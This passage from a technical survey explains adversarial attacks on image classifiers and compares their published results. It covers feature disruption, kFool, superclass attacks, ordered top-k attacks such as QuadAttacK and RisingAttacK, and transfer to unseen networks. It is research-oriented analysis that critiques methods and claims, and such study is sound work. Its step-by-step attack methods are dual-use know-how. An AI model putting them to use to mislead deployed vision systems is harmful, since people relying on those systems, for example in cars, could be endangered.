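and it adds up these values over the layers. For example, suppose that one position has four activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with an average of 2. The first two have a norm of 5 and the last two a norm of 1, so the value is log(1/5), or −1.61. If the attack changes the activations to 1, 0, 4 and 3, the value rises to log(5/1), or 1.61. The features that were strong are now weak, and the network receives strong evidence for things that are not in the photograph.

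Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about which activations support the prediction is crude, but it worked well enough. On ResNet-152, with a budget of 4/255, FDA changed the label on 97.7% of images. The old label fell to an average rank of 380, and the new label had previously ranked 413th on average. None of the three versions of PGD in the same comparison did well on both measures.

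FDA doesn't always have that advantage. In Zhang and colleagues' 2022 test on ResNet-50, FDA left the correct label at an average rank of 620, compared with 753 for cross-entropy. On the network defended with adversarial logit pairing, with a budget of 8/255, FDA changed fewer labels than cross-entropy (80% against 85%) and pushed the old label hardly any further down (rank 82 against 78).

### What a captioning program can still see

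If a photograph's features survive an attack on its label, another program that uses those features should still work to some extent. Ganeshan and colleagues tested this with Show and Tell, which writes captions for photographs. Its image-reading part began as an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, which its developers then trained for two million more steps. The attacker had only the original ImageNet network and used it to compute the perturbations in ten steps, with a budget of 8/255.

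The CIDEr score measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Input to the captioning program | CIDEr score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 103.2 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 48.0 |
| PGD towards the least-likely class | 47.1 |
| Feature disruption | 4.9 |
| Pure noise, with no photograph | 2.8 |

After an ordinary attack, the captions kept nearly half of their score. After feature disruption, they were hardly better than captions for pure noise.

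Similarity between labels probably doesn't fully explain why half the score remained. Ordinary attacks often switch to a similar class, which could keep the score up because a caption about the wrong breed of dog still gets most of the scene right. But the attack towards the least-likely class left the score just as high.

Another possible explanation is that the perturbations were weaker against a network that had changed since the attacker copied it. A second test, in which the attacker had full access to the captioning program, partly supports this. PGD then reduced the score from 94.9 to 31.7, a larger drop that still left a third of the original score. An attack designed for captioning reduced it to 10.8, and feature disruption reduced it to 4.1.

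Together with the feature inversions, these results suggest that changing a label usually removes only part of the information about the photograph. Either kind of attack fully misleads a program that reads only the top label, but a program that reuses the features may recover much of that information after an ordinary attack. Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, also worked on PGD-attacked photographs but failed after feature disruption.

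### The distance out of the first k places

Relative cross-entropy lowers the correct label without aiming for a particular rank. An untargeted, unordered top-k attack succeeds when k wrong classes outrank the correct label. Tursynbek and colleagues extended DeepFool to this goal with an attack called kFool.

To push the correct label out of the top k, an attack must move the image to the far side of k boundaries at once, each between the correct label and another label. DeepFool crosses only the nearest boundary, which leaves the correct label second. The region where the correct label is in the top k grows with k, so the smallest change that takes the image out of it can't get smaller as k increases.

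How much longer it gets depends on the directions of the boundaries. In the earlier redshank example, dowitcher's boundary was 0.4 away and turnstone's 0.5. If the logits are linear functions of the pixels, the smallest perturbation that crosses both is

| Angle between the directions to the two boundaries | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.53 |
| 90° | 0.64 |
| 120° | 0.90 |

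When the directions to the two boundaries agree, the attack only has to move the image the extra distance to the second. When they diverge, moving towards one boundary partly moves the image away from the other. Some agreement is likely, because lowering redshank's logit brings the image closer to every boundary. If the gradients of all the classes' logits were equal in length and at right angles to one another, the directions to any two boundaries would be 60° apart.

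kFool moves along the bisector, the direction halfway between the directions to the boundaries. This is easy to compute but not always the shortest route. With a right angle between the two directions, a straight move along the bisector would cross both boundaries after 0.71, compared with the minimum of 0.64.

kFool needed a perturbation of 0.0061 to push the correct label out of the top five, about two and a half times DeepFool's 0.0024. If the five boundaries were equally distant, the perturbation would be multiplied by √5, or about 2.2, if they were at right angles to each other, and by only 1.3 if they were at 60°. The measured ratio is higher than both, probably because the fifth boundary is further away than the first and because the bisector isn't the shortest route.

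An attack that stops as soon as it reaches this goal should leave the correct label just outside the first k places, for the same reason that DeepFool leaves it second. With k = 5, the label would usually be sixth. This removes it from a list of five suggestions and takes a far smaller change to the image than sending it to rank 1,000. Black-box versions of the attack search for the same region using only the classifier's outputs.

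### Leaving the broad category

A superclass attack succeeds only if the new top label belongs to a different broad category from the correct one, regardless of where the correct label ranks. Among the four redshank outcomes, "mask first" succeeds although redshank is still second. "Redshank last" fails because its top label, turnstone, is also a wading bird.

Ordinary attacks are poorly suited to pushing the correct label far down the ranking. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, counted how many of a network's errors stayed within the correct broad category. CIFAR-100 has 20 categories of five classes each, so about 5% of errors would do so if the category were random. Untargeted PGD caused many more errors than the network made without an attack, but the share that stayed within the correct category was similar,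 at 36.8% with PGD and 33.7% without it.

Ma and colleagues therefore ran a targeted attack toward each class outside the category in turn, until one succeeded. This is slow when there are many classes. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, sped it up by trying the classes with the highest logits first. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, trying every class in the original order took 2,030 minutes for 5,000 images and left 20.6% of them in the correct category. Sorting the classes by logit reduced the time to 1,530 minutes with the same result. Trying only the five highest-ranked outside classes took nine minutes and left 21.9%, so when any outside class worked as a target, one of the top five nearly always did.

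A single untargeted run can be faster still, but it needs a loss that covers the whole category. Adding up the cross-entropies of the category's classes seems natural and works badly. Suppose the category in the redshank example consists of redshank, turnstone and dowitcher. The summed loss has a gradient of three times a class's probability, minus 1 if the class is in the category:

- redshank: 3 × 0.654 − 1 = +0.96
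- turnstone: 3 × 0.241 − 1 = −0.28
- dowitcher: 3 × 0.089 − 1 = −0.73

The attack would begin by raising the score of redshank, the correct label. Each cross-entropy term lowers the score of its own class and raises the scores of all the others, and the two terms that raise redshank's score outweigh the one that lowers it.

A margin between categories avoids this conflict. One version subtracts the highest logit inside the category from the highest logit outside it, which gives 1 − 5 = −4 for redshank. The attack lowers redshank's logit first, then turnstone's if turnstone becomes the highest in the category. Kumano and colleagues compared 15 losses for single runs. A margin that sums the category's logits, each weighted by its probability, worked best with 100 steps, while a version that uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials worked best with one step.

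The table shows the share of images whose predicted label was still in the correct broad category after an attack with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. It shows the best loss for each attack.

| Images and network | No attack | Ordinary untargeted attack | Superclass attack, single run | Superclass attack, several targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 87.5% | 26.5% | 0% | 0% |
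| CIFAR-100, adversarially trained | 76.5% | 43.1% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 81.7% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 64.2% | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Testing the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with only the ordinary attack would overstate the robustness of its broad-category predictions by about 17 percentage points. The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where the categories in this test had fewer than two classes on average, so an ordinary attack often moved the prediction to another category by chance.

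The categories in these tests group classes that look alike or have related meanings, but an attacker could group them by danger instead. Kumano and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a Persian cat for a sign showing a minimum speed of 120 km/h.

Some classifiers choose a broad category first and then pass the image to a separate classifier for that category. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes two attacks on such a system. One stops when the broad category changes, and the other changes the specific label within the same category. If the first attack succeeds, the image goes to a classifier for the wrong category, so the correct label may not appear anywhere in the final ranking.

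## Can an attack dictate the first k places in order?

In an ordered top-k attack, the attacker chooses k wrong labels and the order in which they must fill the first k places. A successful attack therefore also leaves the correct label at rank k + 1 or lower. An attack that only pushes the correct label down the ranking mostly doesn't specify which labels end up above it.

An ordinary targeted attack does not guarantee the order of the first k places. In *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019), Zhang and Wu ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet-50 with a single target. It succeeded on almost every image, but with 30 iterations for each of nine values of the constant c, the correct label stayed in the top five on 50.5% of images. With 1,000 iterations per value, the attack found smaller perturbations, and the correct label stayed in the top five on 87.0% of images.

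### The goal as C − 1 inequalities

With C classes, k − 1 inequalities put the targets in order, and C − k more keep the last target above every other class. Paniagua and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on QuadAttacK, give an example with five classes in which classes 2, 3 and 1 must take the first three places in that order. They write the four inequalities as a matrix with one row per inequality and one column per class:

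| Inequality | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 above 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 above 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 above 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Multiplying a row by the five logits gives the lead of one class over another, and the attack succeeds when all four leads are positive. Suppose the logits of classes 1 to 5 are 0, 4, 3, 5 and 1, so the ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The leads are 1, 3, −5 and −1. The three targets, classes 2, 3 and 1, are already in the right order among themselves, but classes 4 and 5 are still above class 1.

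These conditions are simple to state in terms of the logits but complicated in terms of the pixels, because the logits depend on the pixels through the entire network. The four published methods differ mainly in how they handle this complexity.

### The extended margin loss

Zhang and Wu's baseline extends the Carlini–Wagner loss to several targets:

loss = sum over i from 1 to k of max(0, highest logit outside the first i targets − logit of target i)

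With k = 1 this is the ordinary targeted loss with κ = 0. For the logits above it is (5 − 4) + (5 − 3) + (5 − 0) = 8, and it reaches 0 when the targets fill the first places in order, apart from possible ties. (The 2023 paper restates the loss with the lowest logit among the first i targets in place of the logit of target i. Both versions give 8 here.)

Paniagua and colleagues point out that this loss can destroy an order that the attack has already reached. In the example, its gradient lowers class 4 with a weight of 3 and raises classes 1, 2 and 3 with a weight of 1 each. No part of it keeps the three targets in order. If the logits could move independently, the equal pushes would preserve the order. But the attack changes pixels, and the same pixels affect all the logits by different amounts. If class 1 responds much more strongly than the others, the next ranking could be 1, 3, 2, 4,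 5, with all three targets above classes 4 and 5 but in the wrong order.

The loss then becomes positive for the broken inequalities, and later steps can repair them. These repairs take iterations, which matters most when the attacker has few. With 1,000 iterations per constant, the extended margin loss put five random targets in order on every image in Zhang and Wu's tests.

### Adversarial distillation

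Distillation normally trains one network to reproduce another's probabilities. Zhang and Wu instead design the target probabilities and change the image until the classifier's output resembles them.

They start by choosing a logit for each class. The first target gets 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4, and so on in steps of 0.3. Every other class gets a small logit proportional to the average similarity between its name and the targets' names, measured with word vectors. A simpler version ignores similarity and gives all non-target classes a logit of almost 0. With five targets on ImageNet, the simpler version gives the targets softmax probabilities of 0.33, 0.24, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10, and the other 995 classes share the remaining 1.5%.

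The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution p is from another distribution q:

loss = sum over all classes of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the classifier's output and q is the design. The loss is 0 only when every probability matches, but the goal requires only that the first k places be in the right order. Suppose an attack on the redshank photograph reaches logits of 5 for mask, 4 for crane, 3 for dowitcher, 2 for redshank and 1 for turnstone. The order "mask, crane, dowitcher" is correct, but the loss under the simpler design is still 0.38, so the attack keeps adjusting probabilities that no longer matter. The fixed steps of 0.3 also limit the number of targets, because a 35th would get a logit of −0.2, below the classes it should outrank.

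On DenseNet-121, with five random targets and 30 iterations per constant, distillation succeeded on 92.7% of images and the extended margin loss on 73.7%. Success depended heavily on the choice of targets. For the hardest of the target lists tried on each ResNet-50 image, distillation succeeded on 49.8% of images and the margin loss on 0.7%.

In the longer search, controlling more places required larger perturbations. On ResNet-50, the average L2 perturbation rose from 0.47 with one target to 1.35 with five for distillation, and from 0.52 to 2.16 for the margin loss. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.043 for distillation with five targets, which is above the common limit of 8/255, or 0.0314.

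### QuadAttacK

QuadAttacK uses the inequalities directly as constraints instead of replacing them with a loss. The logits are a linear function of the features, so a linear inequality between logits is also a linear inequality in the features. QuadAttacK finds the nearest feature vector that satisfies all of them by solving a quadratic programme, which minimises a quadratic function (here a squared distance) under linear constraints. Any local minimum of this kind of problem is also a global minimum, and standard software solves it reliably.

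Each iteration has four steps:

- Run the current image through the network and record its features.
- Find the nearest feature vector for which every required lead is at least 0.2.
- Use back-propagation to calculate how each pixel affects the distance between the current features and that vector, and take one step that reduces the distance while keeping the perturbation small.
- Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

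The required lead of 0.2 keeps the solution from being a tie. The redshank example shows this if we pretend that an attacker could set the five logits freely. The closest logits that put mask, crane and dowitcher first, each with a lead of 0.2, are

| Class | Original logit | New logit |
|---|---|---|
| mask | 0 | 2.96 |
| crane | 1 | 2.76 |
| dowitcher | 3 | 2.56 |
| redshank | 5 | 2.36 |
| turnstone | 4 | 2.36 |

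Dowitcher's logit falls although dowitcher is a target, because mask and crane would otherwise have to rise further. The total change has an L2 length of 4.66, compared with 3.90 for putting mask first with the same lead and leaving the other places open. Dictating three places requires a change only 19% larger in this example, a far smaller increase than in Zhang and Wu's tests, where the logits could not move freely.

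The quadratic programme has a solution only if some feature vector produces the required order, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose a classifier has a single feature z and logits of z for redshank, −z for dowitcher and −1 for turnstone. The larger of z and −z is always at least 0, so turnstone can never come first. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for 1,000 classes, which allows any order unless the weights of some classes are exact combinations of others. ViT-B has only 768 features, so it can't produce some complete orderings of the 1,000 classes, though an attack may still be able to dictate the first 20 places.

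A solution in feature space may also be one that no image can produce. ResNet-50's features are averages of values that are never negative, but the published programme allows negative features. If the solution contains any, the back-propagation step moves the image towards a target it can't reach.

Paniagua and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with five random target lists for each. They started every attack from faint random noise and reset the optimiser after a few warm-up steps. This helped all the methods, but QuadAttacK most. With ten targets and a single run of 60 iterations, the average success rates were

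| Network | Extended margin loss | Adversarial distillation | QuadAttacK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.9% | 51.1% | 99.6% |
| ViT-B | 0% | 0% | 84.8% |
| DeiT-S | 0% | 5.3% | 97.8% |

With 20 targets, both older methods failed on every image. QuadAttacK succeeded in 25.5% of attempts against ResNet-50, 59.6% against ViT-B, 75.0% against DeiT-S and 91.8% against DenseNet-121. With one target, the three methods were about equally successful.

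QuadAttacK takes longer per iteration than distillation. On ResNet-50, it completed 2.47 iterations per second and distillation completed 32.02, so distillation could have run almost 780 iterations in the time QuadAttacK needed for 60. But speed explains little of the gap at ten targets, because distillation still succeeded on only 20.2% of attempts when it ran 60 iterations for each of nine constants, 540 in all. The 2023 comparison didn't include searches of 1,000 iterations per constant, which had made the older losses work at five targets. Its success rates of zero therefore apply to short attacks and don't prove that the older losses can't reach ten or 20 places.

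### RisingAttacK

A small change to the feature vector may require a large change to the pixels, and vice versa, so the nearest suitable feature vector may not belong to the nearest suitable image. RisingAttacK (Paniagua et al., 2025) therefore minimises the perturbation to the image itself.

The difficulty is that logits are not linear in the pixels. RisingAttacK approximates them near the current image:

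new logits ≈ current logits + J · (change to the image)

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per logit and one column per pixel value. Each row is the gradient of one logit. Approximating the logits with J makes the inequalities linear in the pixel values. DeepFool and kFool use the same approximation, but RisingAttacK searches for the smallest change that satisfies all the inequalities at once.

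On ImageNet that would be a programme with 999 inequalities and 150,528 unknowns at every iteration. RisingAttacK shrinks it in two ways.

RisingAttacK first reduces the number of logits. It keeps those of the k targets and the 5k highest-ranked other classes, and replaces the rest with a single weighted average that stays close to their maximum. An exact maximum would make the gradient jump whenever a different class came to have the highest logit. With k = 30, this leaves 181 logits and 180 inequalities. As published, the inequalities also keep the 5k other classes in their current order, which the goal doesn't require. The 2023 paper had criticised distillation for ordering classes outside the target list, although RisingAttacK re-sorts them at each iteration, so their order can change during the attack.

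Next it reduces the number of unknowns. Multiplying the Jacobian by the constraint matrix gives what the paper calls the adversarial Jacobian, which describes how each required lead responds to each pixel. A singular value decomposition factors this matrix as U Σ Vᵀ. The first columns of V, the right singular vectors of the paper's title, are perpendicular directions in image space, and the numbers in Σ measure how strongly a step in each direction affects the leads. Under the approximation, a movement perpendicular to all of these directions changes none of the leads, so it would enlarge the perturbation without helping the attack. With k = 30, the programme therefore needs to find at most 180 coefficients, one for each direction, instead of 150,528 pixel changes.

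One step of the printed derivation is invalid. The inequalities have the form UΣε ≤ c, where ε holds the coefficients, and the paper multiplies both sides by Uᵀ to get Σε ≤ Uᵀc. This works for equations but not for inequalities, because Uᵀ can have negative entries. For example, a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 2 don't imply a − b ≤ −1. Leaving U on the left gives a correct programme of the same size, so the idea still works. The measured success rates don't depend on the derivation, since they count how often the finished images have the required ranking.

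A few pixels tend to receive extreme changes, perhaps because the linear approximation is poor there, so RisingAttacK cuts the largest 0.5% of the changes back to the size of the next largest. If it hasn't found a successful image for a set number of iterations, it looks for the smallest change from the current image, which leads to the required order quickly. Otherwise it looks for the smallest change from the original photograph, which makes the total perturbation smaller.

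### RisingAttacK against QuadAttacK

The 2025 tests again used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and five target lists. With 60 iterations, the average success rates were

| Network | Attack | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | QuadAttacK | 99.7% | 98.7% | 83.4% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-50 | RisingAttacK | 95.6% | 99.4% | 83.1% | 66.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | QuadAttacK | 99.98% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 0% |
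| DenseNet-121 | RisingAttacK | 99.9% | 100% | 98.1% | 40.7% |
| ViT-B | QuadAttacK | 99.8% | 91.3% | 78.3% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B | RisingAttacK | 57.1% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| DeiT-B | QuadAttacK | 99.8% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 6.4% |
| DeiT-B | RisingAttacK | 99.9% | 99.96% | 99.6% | 51.5% |

RisingAttacK's advantage is largest at k = 25 and k = 30. With 60 iterations, it had the higher success rate in 20 of the 28 comparisons across all seven values of k and four networks. QuadAttacK had the higher rate in seven, mostly at k = 1 and k = 5.

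The 57.1% success rate for ViT-B at k = 5 is strange. The list for k = 5 consists of the first five labels of the list for k = 10, so any image that matches the longer list also matches the shorter one. RisingAttacK matched the longer list on 99.4% of attempts. The low rate at k = 5 must therefore come from the attack or its settings, not from the network's robustness. An attacker who wanted five labels in order could have targeted ten, which required a larger perturbation that still averaged less than 8/255.

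Some lists are also much easier than others. On DeiT-B with k = 30, the average success rate was 51.5%. All five lists worked on only 3.4% of images, but at least one worked on 98.6%, so an attacker who was free to choose among the lists would nearly always succeed.

RisingAttacK's clearest advantage is its smaller perturbations. The next table gives the largest tested k at which the average L∞ perturbation stayed below 8/255 with 60 iterations, and the seconds per image.

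| Network | Attack | Largest k below 8/255 | Time, k = 1 | Time, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | QuadAttacK | 5 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | RisingAttacK | 20 | 0.6 | 17.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | QuadAttacK | 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | RisingAttacK | 10 | 0.8 | 20.3 |
| ViT-B | QuadAttacK | 5 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| ViT-B | RisingAttacK | 15 | 1.3 | 43.4 |
| DeiT-B | QuadAttacK | 5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
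| DeiT-B | RisingAttacK | 20 | 1.3 | 43.4 |

These averages cover only successful attacks, and some perturbations may exceed 8/255 even where the average does not, so they do not show how often the attacks succeed under a fixed budget.

RisingAttacK is faster for a single target but becomes slow as k grows, because it needs the gradients of 6k + 1 logits at every iteration. Paniagua and colleagues attribute the slowness to their current implementation and plan to address it. Until then, comparing the attacks at equal iterations favors RisingAttacK for long lists. On ResNet-50 with k = 25, RisingAttacK with 30 iterations took 7.1 seconds per image and succeeded on 3.9% of attempts, while QuadAttacK with 60 iterations took 3.4 seconds and succeeded on 60.2%. On ViT-B with k = 30, however, RisingAttacK succeeded on 55.7% in 21.7 seconds and QuadAttacK on 32.7% in 5.2 seconds. A comparison at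 equal running time would show how much of RisingAttacK's advantage comes from the method rather than the extra time.

### The figure of merit

To combine success and perturbation size in one number, the 2025 paper introduces a figure of merit for attack 1 against attack 2:

figure of merit = (success rate 1 / success rate 2) × average of (norm 2 / norm 1) over the L1, L2 and L∞ norms

A value above 1 counts as a win for attack 1. RisingAttacK wins by this measure in almost every case, usually by a factor of more than two.

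QuadAttacK also loses on ViT-B at k = 5, although it fails on only 0.2% of attempts and the other attack fails on 43%. The ratio of success rates is 0.57, but QuadAttacK's perturbations are 3.1, 3.9 and 2.3 times as large in the three norms, an average of 3.1, so the product of the two ratios is about 1.76. However, QuadAttacK's average L∞ perturbation was 0.0288, which is below the paper's own threshold for an invisible change. An attacker who only needs to stay below that threshold would choose QuadAttacK.

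Multiplying the two ratios treats them as interchangeable. An attack that succeeds half as often with perturbations half as large scores 1, which counts as a draw. The norms also exclude failed attempts, which are probably the harder ones, so an attack that succeeds only on easy images can seem to need only small perturbations. Paniagua and colleagues warn that norms are comparable only when success rates are similar, but the figure of merit combines norms and success rates even when they are not.

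The figure of merit is least reliable when one attack almost never succeeds. On ViT-B with k = 20 and 30 iterations, it is 1,611. RisingAttacK succeeded on 49.6% of attempts, and QuadAttacK succeeded on two out of 5,000. One more success for QuadAttacK would have lowered the score by about a third.

The apparent swap of the L1 and L2 headings in the 2025 tables doesn't affect the score, which averages over all three norms. The 2023 tables have the headings in the right order, with L1 values in the hundreds or thousands and L2 values below 10.

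The 2023 paper used a better comparison, plotting each attack's success rate against the size of the L2 perturbation. Readers can see which attack succeeds more often at any given size and decide how large a perturbation is acceptable.

### Why the two sets of results don't combine

Reading the numbers from 2019, 2023 and 2025 as a record of steady progress would be misleading, because the reported success rate of the same attack differs between papers. With k = 20 and 60 iterations, QuadAttacK's success rate on ResNet-50 was 25.5% in the 2023 paper and 83.4% in the 2025 paper. On DenseNet-121, it fell from 91.8% to 83.4%.

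The two papers tested attacks on different trained copies of these networks, with weights from the software package mmpretrain in 2023 and from timm in 2025. Networks with the same design can have different weights if their developers trained them differently. The smaller transformer also changed from DeiT-S to DeiT-B, and the 2025 attacks started from the unaltered image instead of faint noise. Any of these changes could have shifted the results, and the papers don't separate their effects. The 2025 experiments also left out distillation and the extended margin loss.

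The target lists differ too. The 2023 tests used new random lists for each photograph, while the 2025 tests used the same five lists for all 1,000 photographs, with a label replaced only when it was the correct one for the photograph. At k = 1, almost all of the 5,000 attacks therefore aimed at just five labels: mask, crutch, Gila monster, neck brace and grey fox. Five labels are a narrow sample of the 1,000 classes, though this affects both attacks in the same way.

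### Claims beyond the experiments

Paniagua and colleagues present ordered attacks as something regulators already ask for, writing that security evaluations now recommend k greater than 1. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu repeat this in *RisingAttacK*, the slides for their conference talk. Their example is a NIST publication from March 2025, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), but it is about differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what published data reveal about any one person.

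The confusion seems to come from the phrase "top-k". According to the paper, the NIST guidelines cite *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (Durfee and Rogers, 2019), which studies how to pick the k most common items in a database without exposing individual users. Such a system adds noise to protect people's data, not to mislead a classifier. The guidelines are therefore no evidence that evaluators should test image classifiers with ordered attacks.

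RisingAttacK was tested on four ImageNet classifiers, whose designs date from 2015 to 2020. NC State's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI 'See' Whatever You Want*, describes the attack more broadly, as effective against "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems". The release also gives a car's vision system as an example, but the tests didn't include object detection, video or a deployed product. Wu says in the release that the team was starting to examine large language models and hoped to develop defences.

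### Adversarially trained classifiers

All the networks in the three papers had ordinary training and no defence against attacks. It appears to be an open question whether an ordered attack can dictate 10 or 20 places on an adversarially trained classifier. Paniagua and colleagues suggest that defenders could strengthen a network in the directions with the largest singular values, but leave this for future work.

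The success rate of untargeted attacks is a rough upper limit for ordered attacks, because every ordered success is also an untargeted one. On the most robust ImageNet model in the leaderboard survey described earlier, AutoAttack changed the label on 21% of correctly classified photographs within a budget of 4/255. An ordered attack with the same photographs and budget could exceed 21% only by finding errors that AutoAttack missed. It would probably succeed much less often, since it must also control every place down to rank k.

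A 2025 attack by Reza and colleagues has an easier goal, which is to put k chosen labels in the top k places in any order. The attack has no access to the network's gradients.

The ordered tests also leave open how well a dictated order survives small changes to the image. QuadAttacK often reaches the required order with only small gaps between neighbouring targets, which Paniagua and colleagues regard as desirable because the goal is order, not confidence. But an order of 20 targets depends on 20 small leads, and losing any one of them breaks it. Saving the image as whole-number pixel values, compressing it or resizing it could swap two targets and make the attack fail, even if "mask" stayed in first place.

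## What happens to the ranking on a model the attacker has not seen?

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a model they can inspect, the surrogate, and shows the altered image to a different model. The attack works if the two models react similarly to the perturbation. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports two reasons why they often do. The perturbations that fool a model span about 25 independent directions, and a second model shares a significant fraction of them. The decision boundaries of different models also lie close together, whichever direction the image moves in. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which transfer fails.

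### Why a label is easier to remove than to force

Suppose the surrogate and the unseen network give the redshank photograph the same logits. An attack meant to make "mask" the surrogate's top label lowers its logit for "redshank" by 3 and raises its logit for "mask" by 5. The same perturbation changes the unseen network's logits by half as much.

| Class | Unaltered image, both networks | Altered image, surrogate | Altered image, unseen network |
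|---|---|---|---|
| redshank | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| turnstone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| dowitcher | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| crane | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mask | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Mask ranks first on the surrogate, but turnstone ranks first on the unseen network, even though the attack never raised turnstone's logit. Just over a third of the attack's effect must carry over to the unseen network to remove redshank from first place, but more than four fifths must carry over to put mask there.

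Untargeted attacks also transferred far better than targeted ones in the early ImageNet tests in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The 2016 paper also reported a "same mistake effect", in which two models fooled by the same altered image tended to give it the same wrong label, even with 1,000 possible labels.

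### Where transferred errors land

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong labels the unseen models gave. They took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, attacked them with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and collected 289,244 altered images that fooled a network other than the surrogate. In 71.1% of these cases, the new label was already among the unseen network's top five for the unaltered photograph, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. The correct label held first place, so only four wrong labels could count as top-five errors. A random wrong label would be one of them 0.4% of the time. (The paper's text also gives a count that implies a share of about 75%, but 71.1% is the figure in its tables.)

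Ozbulak and colleagues also checked how often the new label belonged to the same WordNet group as the correct one:

| Group of the correct label | Classes in the group | New label in the same group | New label in the original top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 72.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 63.8% |

Most photographs of dogs were relabeled as other canines, but this was not true of manufactured objects. Photographs of mechanisms were hardly ever relabeled as another mechanism, yet nearly two thirds of their new labels came from the top five. As in white-box attacks, a new label can therefore rank close to the original without being similar in meaning.

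Two features of the experiment affect how far the 71.1% generalises. Ozbulak and colleagues used a PGD budget of 38/255, nearly five times the common 8/255, because they wanted a large number of transferred examples. They also checked after every iteration whether the image fooled the other networks, and ran each attack until it produced an adversarial example or reached its iteration limit. If they kept the first version of an image that fooled an unseen network, many of their examples had only just crossed a decision boundary, where the most likely new label is a class that already ranked high. A longer attack might have produced labels that originally ranked lower.

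### How far the correct label falls

The new label's rank doesn't determine how far the correct label falls. Zhang and colleagues measured the correct label's rank on DenseNet-121 after attacks computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. They tested each loss once with plain I-FGSM and once with three techniques that make an attack less dependent on its surrogate. The first adds momentum, so that earlier gradients influence each step. The second randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation, and the third smooths the gradient to approximate an average over shifted copies of the image.

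| Loss | Success, plain attack | Correct label's average rank | Success with the three techniques | Correct label's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 76.5% | 15 | 98.1% | 78 |
| Cross-entropy | 75.4% | 34 | 99.3% | 221 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 75.8% | 72 | 99.2% | 483 |

The success rates are almost equal, but in the plain attack relative cross-entropy pushes the correct label nearly five times as far down the ranking as the margin loss does. The average ranks include the quarter of images on which the correct label stayed first. Without those images, the three averages for the plain attack would be about 19, 45 and 95.

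Relative cross-entropy put the correct label last on every image on ResNet-50, the network it attacked directly, but much of that effect is lost in transfer. How much is lost also depends on the unseen network. On Inception v3, the plain attacks succeeded on only 35% to 37% of images and left the correct label at average ranks of 5 to 13.

These results are compatible with the finding that new labels tend to come from the top five. As in the earlier "redshank last" outcome, a user would see a believable label at the top of the list and might not find the correct one below it.

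Zhang and colleagues also found that I-FGSM transfers better than single-step FGSM when run for enough iterations, which challenges the belief that a stronger attack on the surrogate transfers worse. Researchers had seen I-FGSM transfer less well, but they usually ran it for only a few small steps. They blamed overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate.

### How close a failed target came

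In the targeted tests, Zhang and colleagues recorded the target's rank on the unseen network as well as the attack's success rate. Po+Trip is an older loss designed for targeted transfer.

| Loss, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Target first, plain attack | Target's average rank | Target first with the three techniques | Target's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5% | 321 | 38.2% | 22 |
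| Po+Trip | 1.6% | 236 | 55.3% | 14 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 3.9% | 161 | 70.2% | 4.5 |

The target's average rank of 321 suggests that part of the push towards it did transfer, even though the success rate was only 0.5%. A class picked at random would have an average rank of about 501. On Inception v3 there was no sign of transfer. The plain attacks never put the target first there, and its average rank was between 560 and 607.

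The target's rank also shows how close the misses were. With the three techniques, relative cross-entropy missed on 29.8% of images, and the averages imply that the target's mean rank on those was about 13. Cross-entropy missed on 61.8%, with an implied mean rank of about 35. A few very low-ranked targets can skew a mean, so many of these misses may have been closer than that.

### The logit loss and the target's starting rank

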